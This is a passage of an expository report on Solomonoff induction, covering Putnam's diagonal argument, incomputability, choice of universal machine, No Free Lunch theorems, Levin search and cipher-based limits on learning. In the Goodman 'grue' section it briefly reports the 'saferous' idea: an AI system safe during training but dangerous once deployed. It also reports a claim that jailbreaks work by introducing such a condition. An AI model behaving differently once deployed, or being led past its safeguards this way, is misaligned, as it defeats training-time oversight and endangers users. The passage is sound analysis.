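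Suppose a program could approach M's predictions from below. An endless string of ones is computable, so M must learn it, and after some number of ones its probability for another 1 must exceed one half. The program can estimate this probability after no ones, one 1, two ones and so on, running all the calculations in parallel. Eventually one of the estimates passes one half. Because the estimates only rise toward the true value, the true probability after that many ones must also be above one half.

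Putnam's sequence has a 0 at that position, followed by more ones. M gave the 0 a probability of less than one half, so M loses more than one bit. A sequence with the same initial ones, a 0, and then ones forever is also computable, so M must learn it too, and its probability for a 1 eventually passes one half again. Putnam's sequence has another 0 there, and the procedure repeats forever.

The resulting sequence might begin 1110111110, with run lengths that depend on the universal machine. If a program could approach M's predictions from below, another program could use it to generate this sequence, and M's regret against that second program would be bounded. But M loses more than one bit at each of infinitely many zeros, so its regret is unbounded. Therefore, no program can approach M's predictions from below.

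The construction does not work against M itself, because estimates of M's predictions can fall as well as rise. An estimate of 97 per cent does not guarantee that the true value is above one half, so the program can never determine when to write the 0.

The proof is close to Putnam's original. His second condition was weaker than full computability. It required only that, for any true computable pattern, one could calculate how many more confirming observations would raise the probability of the next one above one half. A predictor that a program could approximate from below would meet this condition. Putnam's 1963 argument had therefore ruled out this version of the escape several years before Levin gave the prior its rigorous form.

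Sterkenburg thinks this failure is serious. Levin's class was appealing because it seemed to contain all possible prediction methods, including a best one, so that M would succeed whenever any method could. But a prediction method has to supply the probability of the next bit, and those probabilities are only limit-computable. If limit-computable predictors count as methods, Putnam's recipe gives, for each of them, a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. The same happens at every higher level, so no level contains a best method.

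If M is not a usable method, there is much less reason to use semimeasures. A plain mixture over all computable probability distributions is also incomputable, but it learns every computable pattern and its probabilities add up to one. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has given up on computability would not prefer this mixture.

### Unlimited time and the halting problem

Popular accounts often say that Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing power. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) compares it to Claude Shannon's work on chess, which described a way to play perfectly given enough computation. A commenter, gjm, replied that the two cases differ. Chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions, so working out perfect play is a finite task. A program exists that would eventually stop with the right answer, although no computer will ever complete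 the task by brute force.

No program does this for M. A computer can run every program of up to N bits for N steps, weight those that match the data, and keep raising N. Its predictions approach M's as N grows, but there is no way to bound the remaining error at any given N, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still turn out to match the data.

The halting problem is the only obstacle to computing M's predictions. A halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given program will stop, would remove it. To find M(x), we write a program that raises its estimate of M(x) from below and stops if the estimate passes one half, then ask the oracle whether the program will stop. Depending on the answer, we ask the same about one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Twenty questions determine M(x) to within a millionth. Another round of questions gives M(x0),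 and dividing M(x0) by M(x) gives the predicted probability that the next bit is 0. If x is improbable enough to need greater accuracy, we ask more questions.

A machine that could complete infinitely many steps would serve as such an oracle. But in a world that contained these machines, people would want to predict them too. The machines could not solve their own halting problem, for the same reason that ordinary machines cannot solve theirs. A predictor with a halting oracle can run M, but Putnam's recipe, given the same oracle, produces a sequence that defeats that predictor.

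According to a comment on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, researchers have found machines with only six internal states whose halting depends on notoriously difficult mathematical problems, although the great majority of small machines are easy to settle. Any one halting question may have a discoverable answer, but Turing's argument shows that no single program can answer them all, and M's value depends on infinitely many of them.

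### The gold standard and what approximation loses

Putnam's theorem implies that a predictor that learns every computable pattern has to be incomputable. Solomonoff did not regard this as a defeat. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he lists incomputability alongside completeness among the features of his theory that bear on building a general problem solver. In a 1997 paper quoted by Neth, he wrote that his prior could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems".

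This defence follows a familiar argument in philosophy that consistency may be a standard worth approaching even though nobody's beliefs are perfectly consistent. A programmer can likewise approach Solomonoff's ideal by limiting the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, then raising the limits as computers improve. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal is useless if ordinary computers cannot even approximate it, so it must be at least limit-computable. M's predictions only just meet this requirement.

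Sterkenburg replies that using such an approximation requires deciding when to stop improving the estimate and make a prediction. If a program decides, the whole arrangement is a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe gives a sequence that the predictor never learns. If no program can decide, the ideal is not within a computer's reach after all. The guarantee that M learns every computable pattern is absent at every stage of the approximation, however high the limits are raised.

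This reply is correct about the full guarantee, but a computable mixture still has the weaker guarantee of bounded regret against every predictor it contains. The program that defeats it lies outside the mixture, and a larger mixture can include that program. Larger mixtures therefore extend the guarantee to more predictors, though never to all computable ones. Moreover, Putnam's sequence comes from a process that runs the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. An opponent in a game or a rival trader might do that, but the weather is unlikely to.

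Legg shows that for any n, a computable predictor can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits if it has one number built in, the count h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To make its next prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed far enough, then follows one that agrees with the data. After enough data, only the programs that print forever get that far, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can calculate h, but for each n some predictor has the correct value built in.

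Storing h takes about n bits, and Legg proves that no other design can be much shorter. If a predictor for all n-bit patterns were much shorter than n bits, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those patterns. The same reasoning applies if programs must run within a time limit. A very powerful learner therefore cannot be a very short program. Legg also shows that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

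Sterkenburg argues that advice to approximate M amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, which people would know to do without the theory. Neth adds that two computable approximations may never agree, however much data they share. The theory has a more specific consequence for the descriptive claim. Any neural network that runs on a computer is a computable predictor, so it cannot have Solomonoff's full guarantee, however closely it imitates M on ordinary data.

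### Whether nature has to be computable

M's convergence to the truth depends on the data having a computable source, or at least one that a program can approach from below. Some philosophers and physicists think that all physical processes are computable, but it is hard to see how anyone would test this. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute do not apply to nature. Sterkenburg adds that it looks arbitrary to claim that the world stops at any particular level of computability.

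The regret bound does not need this assumption, but it is less reassuring if the world contains something incomputable. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes an alien who claims to have a device that decides whether any statement in some powerful system of logic is true. Most people would give this claim a small but positive probability. A prior restricted to hypotheses expressible in that system gives it zero, because, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, such a system cannot define its own truths. One commenter suggests ignoring the possibility because nobody would know how to build a machine to model such a world.

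M has a similar but limited weakness in predicting a halting oracle, a device that reveals, one by one, whether each program on a list halts. Given the number of programs that halt among the first million, a short program can run all million in parallel, wait until that many have stopped, and print the complete list of answers. Encoding that number and the length of the list takes about 50 bits, so M's total loss on a million answers is at most about 50 bits plus the fixed length of the rest of the program. The loss grows without limit as the list gets longer, because no finite program can produce all the answers, but it grows very slowly.

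Widening the hypotheses to cover more exotic devices makes the predictor harder to compute. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines this trade-off for inductive logics that can express all of arithmetic, as scientific theories seem to require. If the logic gives probability one to every arithmetical truth, Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities. They therefore lie above every level of the hierarchy to which M belongs. Mercier and colleagues replace truth with provability, which places the probabilities much lower. They are then definable in arithmetic, but still not computable.

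## Two programming languages, two priors

The halting problem affects every universal prior in the same way, but the priors still differ because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A rule that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another, and there are infinitely many universal machines to choose from. If the choice changes the predictions and no machine is the right one, the universal prior is partly arbitrary.

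### The length of a translator

The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run V's programs, given a translation, some fixed string t makes U behave like V from then on. If p is the shortest program for a string x on V, then t followed by p is a program for x on U. It may not be the shortest one, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|,

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines and |t| is the translator's length in bits. Exchanging the machines gives a limit in the other direction. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, whatever x is.

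The priors obey a similar rule. Coin flips spell out t with probability 2^(−|t|), and after that U prints whatever V would have printed. U's prior therefore gives every string at least 2^(−|t|) times the probability that V's prior gives it, and the regret of U's predictor against V's is at most |t| bits on any data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, draw the consequence for mistakes. On a sequence that a program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. (For AIXI, which has to act as well as predict, they prove that no such theorem holds.)

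Sterkenburg warns that "up to a constant" hides an important question, which is whether the machines or the data are chosen first. If someone fixes the two machines first and then lets the data grow, the difference in complexity per bit of data shrinks towards zero. But if the data come first, the difference can be any size, because someone can still choose the second machine to suit the data. Even with both machines fixed, the two predictors never come to agree on some infinite sequences. No program can generate these sequences, since both predictors would then learn them.

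### What thirty bits are worth

Suppose hypothesis A takes 20 bits on both machines, while hypothesis B takes 5 bits on U and 35 on V. The prior makes B 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as likely as A on U, and A more likely than B by the same factor on V. Changing the language therefore changes the odds by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion.

Undoing this takes 30 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis over the other. The number of observations required depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. If A predicts every observation with certainty and B treats each one as a fair coin toss, 30 observations are enough. If A describes a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and B describes a fair coin, each toss provides an average of only 0.029 bits when A is true, so it takes about 1,030 tosses. If A and B have made the same predictions so far, the data provide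 no evidence for one over the other, and the preference between them depends only on the choice of language.

Only the last case matters for the problem of induction. The identity rule and the cubic from the start of this report agree at 4, 8 and 11. The lengths given there, 20 bits for the identity and 50 for the cubic, assumed a machine on which the identity is easy to write. A different machine could have the cubic built in as a basic instruction, and its programmers might have to write the identity as "the cubic, minus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)". On that machine the identity is the contrived rule, and the prior predicts 9 for 0.

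The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with colours. He defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and someone has already examined it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt the puzzle to AI training. They define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system. Training on safe responses is therefore also training on saferous ones. They suggest that most tricks for getting forbidden answers out of language models work by introducing a condition of this sort.

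The invariance theorem permits gaps far larger than 30 bits. A thousand-byte translator, tiny by the standards of modern software, would allow a gap of up to 8,000 bits. Most hypotheses will shift by much less than the maximum when the language changes, but the theorem gives only the maximum for any particular hypothesis.

### A machine built to favour one string

A designer can favour a chosen prediction through the choice of machine. Take an ordinary universal machine U and any finite string s, and build a machine V that first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints s and then copies the rest of its input. If the bit is 1, V runs U on the rest of its input. V is universal, because any program for U becomes a program for V with a 1 in front. But V's prior gives s a probability of at least one half, however long and patternless s is.

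Let s be a thousand zeros followed by a one. Suppose that U's prior gives a run of a thousand zeros a probability of 2⁻¹⁵, and that by the end of the run its predictor gives another zero a probability close to 1. V's prior gives the same run a probability of just over one half, nearly all of it from the one-bit program for s. After the run, V's predictor therefore gives a one a probability of 99.997 per cent.

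If another zero comes, V's predictor loses 15 bits on that observation. But it had saved 14 bits on the first thousand, so its total loss is only one bit more than U's. That is the length of the translator, and so the largest gap the theorem allows. A guarantee about total loss therefore doesn't rule out a confident prediction that almost everyone would think absurd.

Leike and Hutter prove more generally that mixing a universal prior with any hypothesis of the type it covers gives another universal prior, as long as the original keeps some positive weight. A designer could therefore give 99.9999 per cent of the weight to a single favoured hypothesis and still have a universal prior by the technical definition.

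They also build a machine that has no programs of m bits or fewer, because it reads m extra bits before it runs anything. In their version, the extra bits scramble an agent's actions. A similar machine can waste a predictor's data by using the m extra bits, where m could be a billion, to determine which of the first m bits of output to flip. If the input is random, those m bits of output are independent fair coin tosses. The predictor therefore gives 0 and 1 equal chances for each of the first m bits, whatever pattern the data follow, and learns nothing from them.

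Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural, and few would disagree, but "natural" is hard to define. Defining a natural machine as one with a short description doesn't settle the matter, because the length of a description depends on which other machine is used to interpret it. They report that attempts to single out one universal machine have failed and that no solution is in sight.

### No Free Lunch, twice

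Ebtekar and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorems to explain why we cannot ultimately base the choice of language on experience by favouring one in which the rules that worked in the past are short.

Their version needs only counting. Suppose a rule assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of them. Each unseen input could have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any one unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these rules give each output, so the rules split evenly among the k outputs. The even split among the nineteen possible answers for 0 is an example.

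Preferring low-degree polynomials would favour the identity function, but this amounts to choosing another language, and not always a good one. For example, a programmer can write a rule that returns 0 for every number below 10 and 10 for the rest in a few characters, but low-degree polynomials fit it poorly.

Statistical theory cannot break the tie either, because its guarantees depend on how flexible a family of rules is. Adding a fixed function, such as x³ − 4x², to every rule in a family does not change its flexibility, so the straight lines and the family containing the cubic get the same guarantees.

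Past problems don't help a learner choose between rules, because a series of problems is itself one larger problem. There are 19¹⁹ possible rules on the numbers 0 to 18, about two septillion. If these rules are numbered and a learner solves a series of problems, recording the correct rule each time, the record is the beginning of a function from problem numbers to rule numbers, so the same counting applies to it. However long the record is, it has exactly as many continuations in which the next rule is the identity as continuations in which it is the cubic. A learner who infers from a hundred successes that short programs tend to be right has already assumed that the pattern will continue.

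Ebtekar and colleagues think that the first bias came from physics. In their imaginary population, survivors did no better than chance because every rule started out equally common. In real chemistry, molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so rules that small circuits can compute are more common than others. Creatures that begin with such rules do well if their surroundings test them on such rules. This explains how evolution could get started, but it gives no reason to expect simple rules in the future.

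### How compressible real data are

The No Free Lunch theorems average over all conceivable rules, nearly all of which have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier answer to the theorems by measuring how much real data differ from patternless data. It used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a dataset, such as the names of objects in photographs.

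A network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can use these probabilities to store the true label in about as many bits as the network's log loss on it. Adding the sizes of the network's compressed parameters and the decompression software gives an upper limit on the complexity of the labels, given the inputs. Without a network, the labels of 50,000 pictures in ten equally common classes take about 166,000 bits to store. Goldblum and colleagues got well below the equivalent no-network figure on two standard image collections and most of the tables of data they tried, even with the network and software included. Random labels have at most about a one in a billion chance of shrinking by 31 bits or more, so these labels were almost certainly not random.

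They also proved their own No Free Lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then almost certainly no classifier can beat guessing by a total of many more bits than its own description contains, so it can succeed only by storing the answers. This limit doesn't apply to compressible data.

Their networks were also biased toward simple rules, even on data very different from what they were designed for. The team took tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and fed the pictures to networks built for photographs. The networks did well even though the tables have no spatial structure for them to exploit. The team also calculated limits on the networks' error from how far the trained networks could be compressed, and these limits accounted for most of their performance. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI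 released in 2020, gave exponentially more probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate. This bias was stronger in larger versions, and even language models with random, untrained weights had some of it.

The formula behind such limits is useful for judging when the choice of language matters. With probability 1 − δ, a classifier's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training cases by at most

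√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the classifier's complexity in bits. For a 10,000-bit classifier, 50,000 training cases and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the limit is 26 percentage points. Moving to a language in which the classifier takes 30 bits more adds less than a tenth of a point. A language that added a million bits would raise the limit above 100 points and make it worthless. With plenty of data, then, the choice among ordinary programming languages hardly affects these guarantees, though a perverse language could still destroy them.

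Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Goldblum's team measured complexity in languages people already find convenient, on data they had already collected. The measurements are good evidence that today's networks and data share a bias. But they cover past successes, and the counting argument applies to those too, so a sceptic could accept every measurement and still expect the match to end tomorrow.

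### Neth's dilemma

Many defenders of the universal prior argue instead that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the predictions of two such priors converge as they see the same data, except on a set of infinite sequences that has probability zero under both.

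Critics object that nobody can compute these priors, and the usual reply is that people can compute approximations. Neth argues that this reply cannot be combined with the defence that different priors converge. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can generate. One computable prior may give positive probability to a sequence that another rules out, and the convergence theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then no longer applies.

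Laplace's rule and the repaired version of it from the last section provide an example. The repaired version gives half its weight to "repeat 01" and half to Laplace's rule. If the data are 010101 without end, the repaired version soon gives a probability close to one to the alternation continuing forever. Laplace's rule always gives this zero probability, and it continues to give each next bit a probability of about one half. Their disagreement about the future as a whole therefore grows as the data come in. Neth cites a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart according to which this can happen quite generally. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards total disagreement.

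Defenders of Solomonoff therefore have to choose between the incomputable prior and approximations to it. If they keep the incomputable prior, the choice of programming language stops mattering in the long run, but no person or machine can use that prior. If they use approximations, they need some other reason to prefer a natural programming language to a perverse one. Even agreeing on a language would not be enough, because two ways of approximating the same prior can also diverge.

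Neth considers two responses to this problem. The first is to admit only approximations that agree about what has probability zero, but then all of them would rule out some computable sequence in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. The second is to treat the incomputable prior as one's real opinion and the approximations as tools for working it out. Neth doubts that anything physical can hold an opinion that no physical process could calculate. Sterkenburg likewise observes that two finite approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when the data come from a computable source.

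The dilemma is less severe for any two predictors if someone has the code of both. They can give half the weight to each, and the mixture will never be more than one bit behind either. The repaired version in the example is such a mixture. But there is no longer any assurance that learners who have never compared their programs will end up agreeing.

### Counting what the learner already has

In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed favouring predictors that are accessible to the learner, instead of trying to find the right programming language. They start from an idea of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. No predictor is best among all those that can be defined mathematically, but most of these don't matter because nobody could ever obtain them. A learner should aim to do nearly as well as any predictor it could plausibly have used, but it doesn't need to match a program that happens to contain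 next year's sports results.

Whether a learner can reach a predictor depends on what the learner already has, called its information vantage point. The model case is an AI program that runs on a computer and types commands into it. A short command can fetch a programming language, a library of statistical software or a trained language model, but not next year's share prices or a stranger's private files.

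More data does not always make more information accessible. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible book of 410 pages. The library has the answers to any test, but directions to the right book would be as long as the book.

The formal version gives the universal machine a second input, called an oracle. This oracle is an ordinary store of data, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web and the learner's own files, and it cannot solve the halting problem. The new prior, M^q, is the probability of each output when the machine runs random programs that can consult the store q.

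If the learner already has an interpreter for a better language in the store, a program needs only the interpreter's address to use that language. An address that picks out one file among a million takes about 20 bits, whether the file is 8,000 bits long or 8 million. If a community has several favourite machines, it can put interpreters for all of them at the front of the store, where a few bits are enough to select one.

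The main theorem is the sharper regret bound mentioned earlier, which limits how far any rival can beat this predictor. Let p be the rival's complete code, including any data it contains, and let x be the observations. Then

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant.

I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on x would fall if it could read the rival's code in addition to its store. It measures the information about x that the code adds to what is in the store.

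The proof compares the learner with an imaginary predictor that can read both p and q. That predictor can run the rival's code and ignore everything else, so its loss is at most a constant more than the rival's. The learner has only q, and by definition its loss is I(p : x | q) bits more than the imaginary predictor's. Adding the two differences gives the theorem.

Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses and the rival's programmer has seen the results. The rival loses nothing, while the learner loses about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about the tosses. If the programmer has not seen the results, even long or ingenious code can contain that information only by luck.

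A second theorem makes the last remark exact. Suppose a procedure writes the rival's code using the learner's store and any number of random bits. On average, the code will contain no more information about the data than the length of the procedure, plus a constant. The probability that it exceeds this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k), so the probability of a 30-bit excess is less than one in a billion. If human designers are physical systems that a computer could imitate, the theorem also covers them, so they cannot invent knowledge of the data, although they can give a learner everything they know.

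### What is left of simplicity

The new approach distinguishes the identity from the cubic, but the distinction depends on which instructions are built in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is easy to write a learner that settles on the identity after the first observation. To settle on the cubic before seeing 4, 8 and 11, a program would have to contain information equivalent to those three observations. That is a fair description for people, because the cubic's formula was constructed from those numbers. But a creature with the cubic among its stored instructions would find it as easy to use as people find the identity, and the theorem would apply equally well to that creature.

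The rigged machine that expects a one after a thousand zeros also passes the test. It amounts to an ordinary machine with one string stored at a very short address, and its total loss never exceeds the ordinary machine's by more than a bit. The theorem therefore limits the learner's total loss relative to alternatives it could have had. It does not guarantee that the predictions will be right, or that two learners with different stores will agree after a small amount of data. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the world has any structure, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

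That is still more than the invariance theorem provides. The theorem's constant could be as long as all of a rival's software. Now the software adds only the length of an address if the learner can download it, and nothing if it has no bearing on the data. Knowledge that anyone could compute also adds little. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computation even Plato might have found the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A learner in 1960 would be at a real disadvantage only on facts that no calculation could supply, such as later fashions or the readings of telescopes not yet built.

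The machine that reads the store must still be chosen, and an awkward choice could make the constants enormous. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a minimal machine that everyone can agree on, perhaps one close to the basic operations of physics, and observe that a suitable choice keeps all their constants small. This again appeals to naturalness, though for a much smaller component. Sterkenburg objects to such appeals in general because arguments for a preferred machine look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias. The 2026 approach is close to his view, since it treats the learner's background information as the bias, which should be stated.

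Another choice is where background ends and data begin. Suppose a learner has seen a long run of zeros. If the zeros count as data, the probability it gives to a one falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If they count as background and the learner starts afresh, the theorem requires it to do nearly as well as predictors scored only on what comes next, including "always one". The probability it gives to a one therefore never falls below some fixed positive level, however many zeros the background contains. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task, but the limit on total regret grows with the number of tasks.

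The guarantee also depends on measuring performance by log loss, which lets the learner hedge. If the learner has to name the next bit and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it is wrong every time. One of the two simplest rules, "always zero" and "always one", is right at least half the time on the same sequence, although neither contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, because producing it requires the learner's own incomputable probabilities.

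Neth's dilemma remains for the same reason. M^q is no more computable than M, and two working systems with different stores or time limits may still diverge forever. An approximation can keep part of the guarantee by running all programs in parallel and halving a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length. It then competes with every rival whose program is short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program.

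## Levin's universal search and the cost of finding a short program

A mixture over all programs takes one line to define, but a real learner has to find programs before it can use them. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that searches through every possible program. It shows how quickly search time grows with the length of the program that solves the problem.

### Running every program at once

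Levin's method is for problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number may take years, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces universal search with an example of two methods for solving the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them and stop when either produces a correct answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin extended this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time. A program of L bits gets a share of 2^(−L), half as much as a program one bit shorter. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1.

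An ordinary computer can do this in phases. In phase 3, it runs each one-bit program for four steps, each two-bit program for two steps and each three-bit program for one step, and checks anything they print. If nothing passes the check, phase 4 starts again with twice as many steps for each program and adds the four-bit programs. A program that would run forever gets only a limited number of steps in each phase, so the search works without determining which programs halt.

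Suppose a program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets a 2^(−L) share of the time, so it finishes when the whole search has taken about 2^L × t steps. Restarting in every phase multiplies this by at most four.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has built several systems on Levin's idea, points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) that the factor 2^L may be huge but does not depend on the size of the problem. So if a fast method for factoring exists, Levin's search is already fast in the mathematician's sense, even if nobody knows what that method is, because the search's running time grows no faster with the size of the number than the method's does.

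### From seconds to billions of years

The factor 2^L makes the search impractical. The times below are for a computer that takes a billion steps a second and a solver that needs 1,000 steps.

| Length of the solver | Steps in the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 17 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 38 billion years |

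Searching for an 80-bit program, which is only as long as ten characters of ordinary text, would take almost three times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could find programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

A solver's running time matters much less than its length. Making it a thousand times slower lengthens the search about as much as adding ten bits to the program. The search therefore favours programs with a small Levin complexity, L + log₂ t, where L is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. A 40-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a Levin complexity of about 50, and so does a 30-bit program that takes a million.

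Levin's search can also look for explanations of data by testing whether each program prints the observations so far. This search always ends, because some program stores the observations and prints them. The program it finds may be longer than the shortest one but faster.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a way to avoid the factor 2^L. The method also searches for a mathematical proof that some program gives the right answers within a certain time. It needs no checker, but it replaces the multiplying factor with an even larger fixed delay.

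These figures matter for the claim that intelligence is just search over programs. Levin's method is a few lines long, covers every program and eventually solves every problem that has a checkable solution. Anyone who makes the claim must therefore explain what a capable mathematician has that Levin's method lacks. The natural answer is a better order in which to try things, but then the source of that order also needs explaining.

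### What experience is worth

Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s that a solver can use earlier problems to shorten the programs it needs for new ones. When the solver has met a useful routine before, it can give the routine a short name, which shortens every program that uses the routine.

Suppose the 80-bit program contains two routines of 24 bits each. If earlier problems called for these routines on their own, the search would have found each in about 17 seconds. Giving each a four-bit name shortens the long program to 80 − 48 + 8 = 40 bits, which cuts the search for it from 38 billion years to 13 days. The shares of time still have to add up to one, so if half of all the time goes to programs that use the named routines, every other program takes twice as long to find. This slowdown is small compared with the time saved if the routines keep being useful, but nothing offsets it if they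 don't.

Somebody also has to set the two easy problems first. An adaptive version of Levin's search changes the programs' shares of running time after each success. According to Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003), each search is optimal for the current shares, but nothing guarantees that the changes to them are good.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build a theory of learning on this idea. In most of machine learning, data are valuable because they reduce errors. With a reliable checker, an exhaustive search will get the right answer sooner or later without any data, so all that data can save is time. Their main theorem gives the largest possible saving as

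log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where h is the sequence of steps that leads to a solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shorten the shortest description of h. In the example above, the two routines save 40 bits, so the search runs 2⁴⁰ times as fast, or about a trillion times.

Besides a checker, the theorem needs an unusual measure of time. Suppose two machines have to find a 40-bit password. One tries every possibility, which takes about a trillion attempts. The other guesses the first 20 bits at random and tries every possibility for the rest. If the guess is right, it succeeds within about a million attempts, but the chance of that is one in a million. Achille and Soatto define "proper time" as the length of a successful run divided by its probability, which gives a trillion for both machines. This prevents a lucky run from counting as a fast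 method. With that definition, the proof takes only a line of algebra, as they acknowledge.

They apply the same reasoning to language models that work through a problem in steps. If a model samples chains of reasoning one at a time and follows each to its end, the average time can be infinite, because a few chains may never end. It is better to keep several chains open and divide the time among them, as Levin's method does.

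Their theory is a problem for anyone who thinks the universal prior describes the world, because it limits how much past solutions could help with new problems. If the solution to each problem were drawn independently from that prior, the chance that n earlier solutions shared more than k bits with the next would be at most a constant times n × 2^(−k). A thousand solved problems would then almost never save more than a few dozen bits, and usually far less. More generally, the saving in bits cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generates the problems, so Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when that process is complex. But even a process of only 100 bits would allow a speed-up of 2¹⁰⁰. Their conclusion also depends on the problems being independent, whereas Solomonoff applied his prior to a whole history as one sequence, and a short program for a whole history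 can use the same routine many times.

Achille and Soatto also argue that a system with unlimited time has no reason to learn, since it could, for example, play perfect chess by working through all the possible moves. They expect that as models and their time budgets grow together, the amount a model has to learn will rise and then fall, until the model solves everything by brute force. They derive this prediction from theory and do not test it.

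### A short program that nobody can find

Neither Solomonoff's theory nor the formula for the speed-up counts the time it takes to get information out of the data, even though that time can be very long when the data is encrypted.

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. A programmer can also use one to produce random-looking numbers by picking a key and encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on. JAX, a machine learning library, generates its random numbers this way, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

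Suppose a cipher's instructions take 5,000 bits and its key takes 256. Together they form a 5,256-bit program that prints the output forever, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 5,256 bits on it in total. A predictor that treats the output as coin tosses loses one bit on every digit. Solomonoff's predictor must therefore start to learn the pattern and do better than coin-tossing within about 5,256 digits, which is less than a kilobyte.

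No feasible learner is known to do this with a good cipher. Even someone who knows how the cipher works still has to find the key, and no known attack is fast enough to be practical. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys at a million a second would take more than 10⁶³ years.

It is possible that somebody will discover a much faster attack. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nobody has proved this. If they do exist, then there are short, fast programs whose output no polynomial-time method can predict noticeably better than chance. (A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.)

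Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) write in their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that classical Kolmogorov complexity is "not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning". A theory of efficient learning must also account for how long short programs take to run, and how hard it is to find them or even to recognise that one exists. If the cryptographers' assumption holds, the most general learning tasks are infeasible, though narrower ones may be feasible.

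This weakens the claim that the universal prior sets the standard for every learner. A forecaster who gives each bit of a cipher's output a probability of one half falls behind the ideal by a margin that grows without limit, even though no one knows a practical way to improve the forecasts. The ideal still describes what the data contain, but it is much less useful for judging learners with finite time, because they all fall short of it in the same way.

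The cipher also exposes a gap in Achille and Soatto's theory. A long enough stretch of output determines the key, so by their formula the output contains all 256 bits of information about the key and allows a speed-up of 2²⁵⁶. But the only known way to extract those bits is the exhaustive search that the speed-up would avoid.

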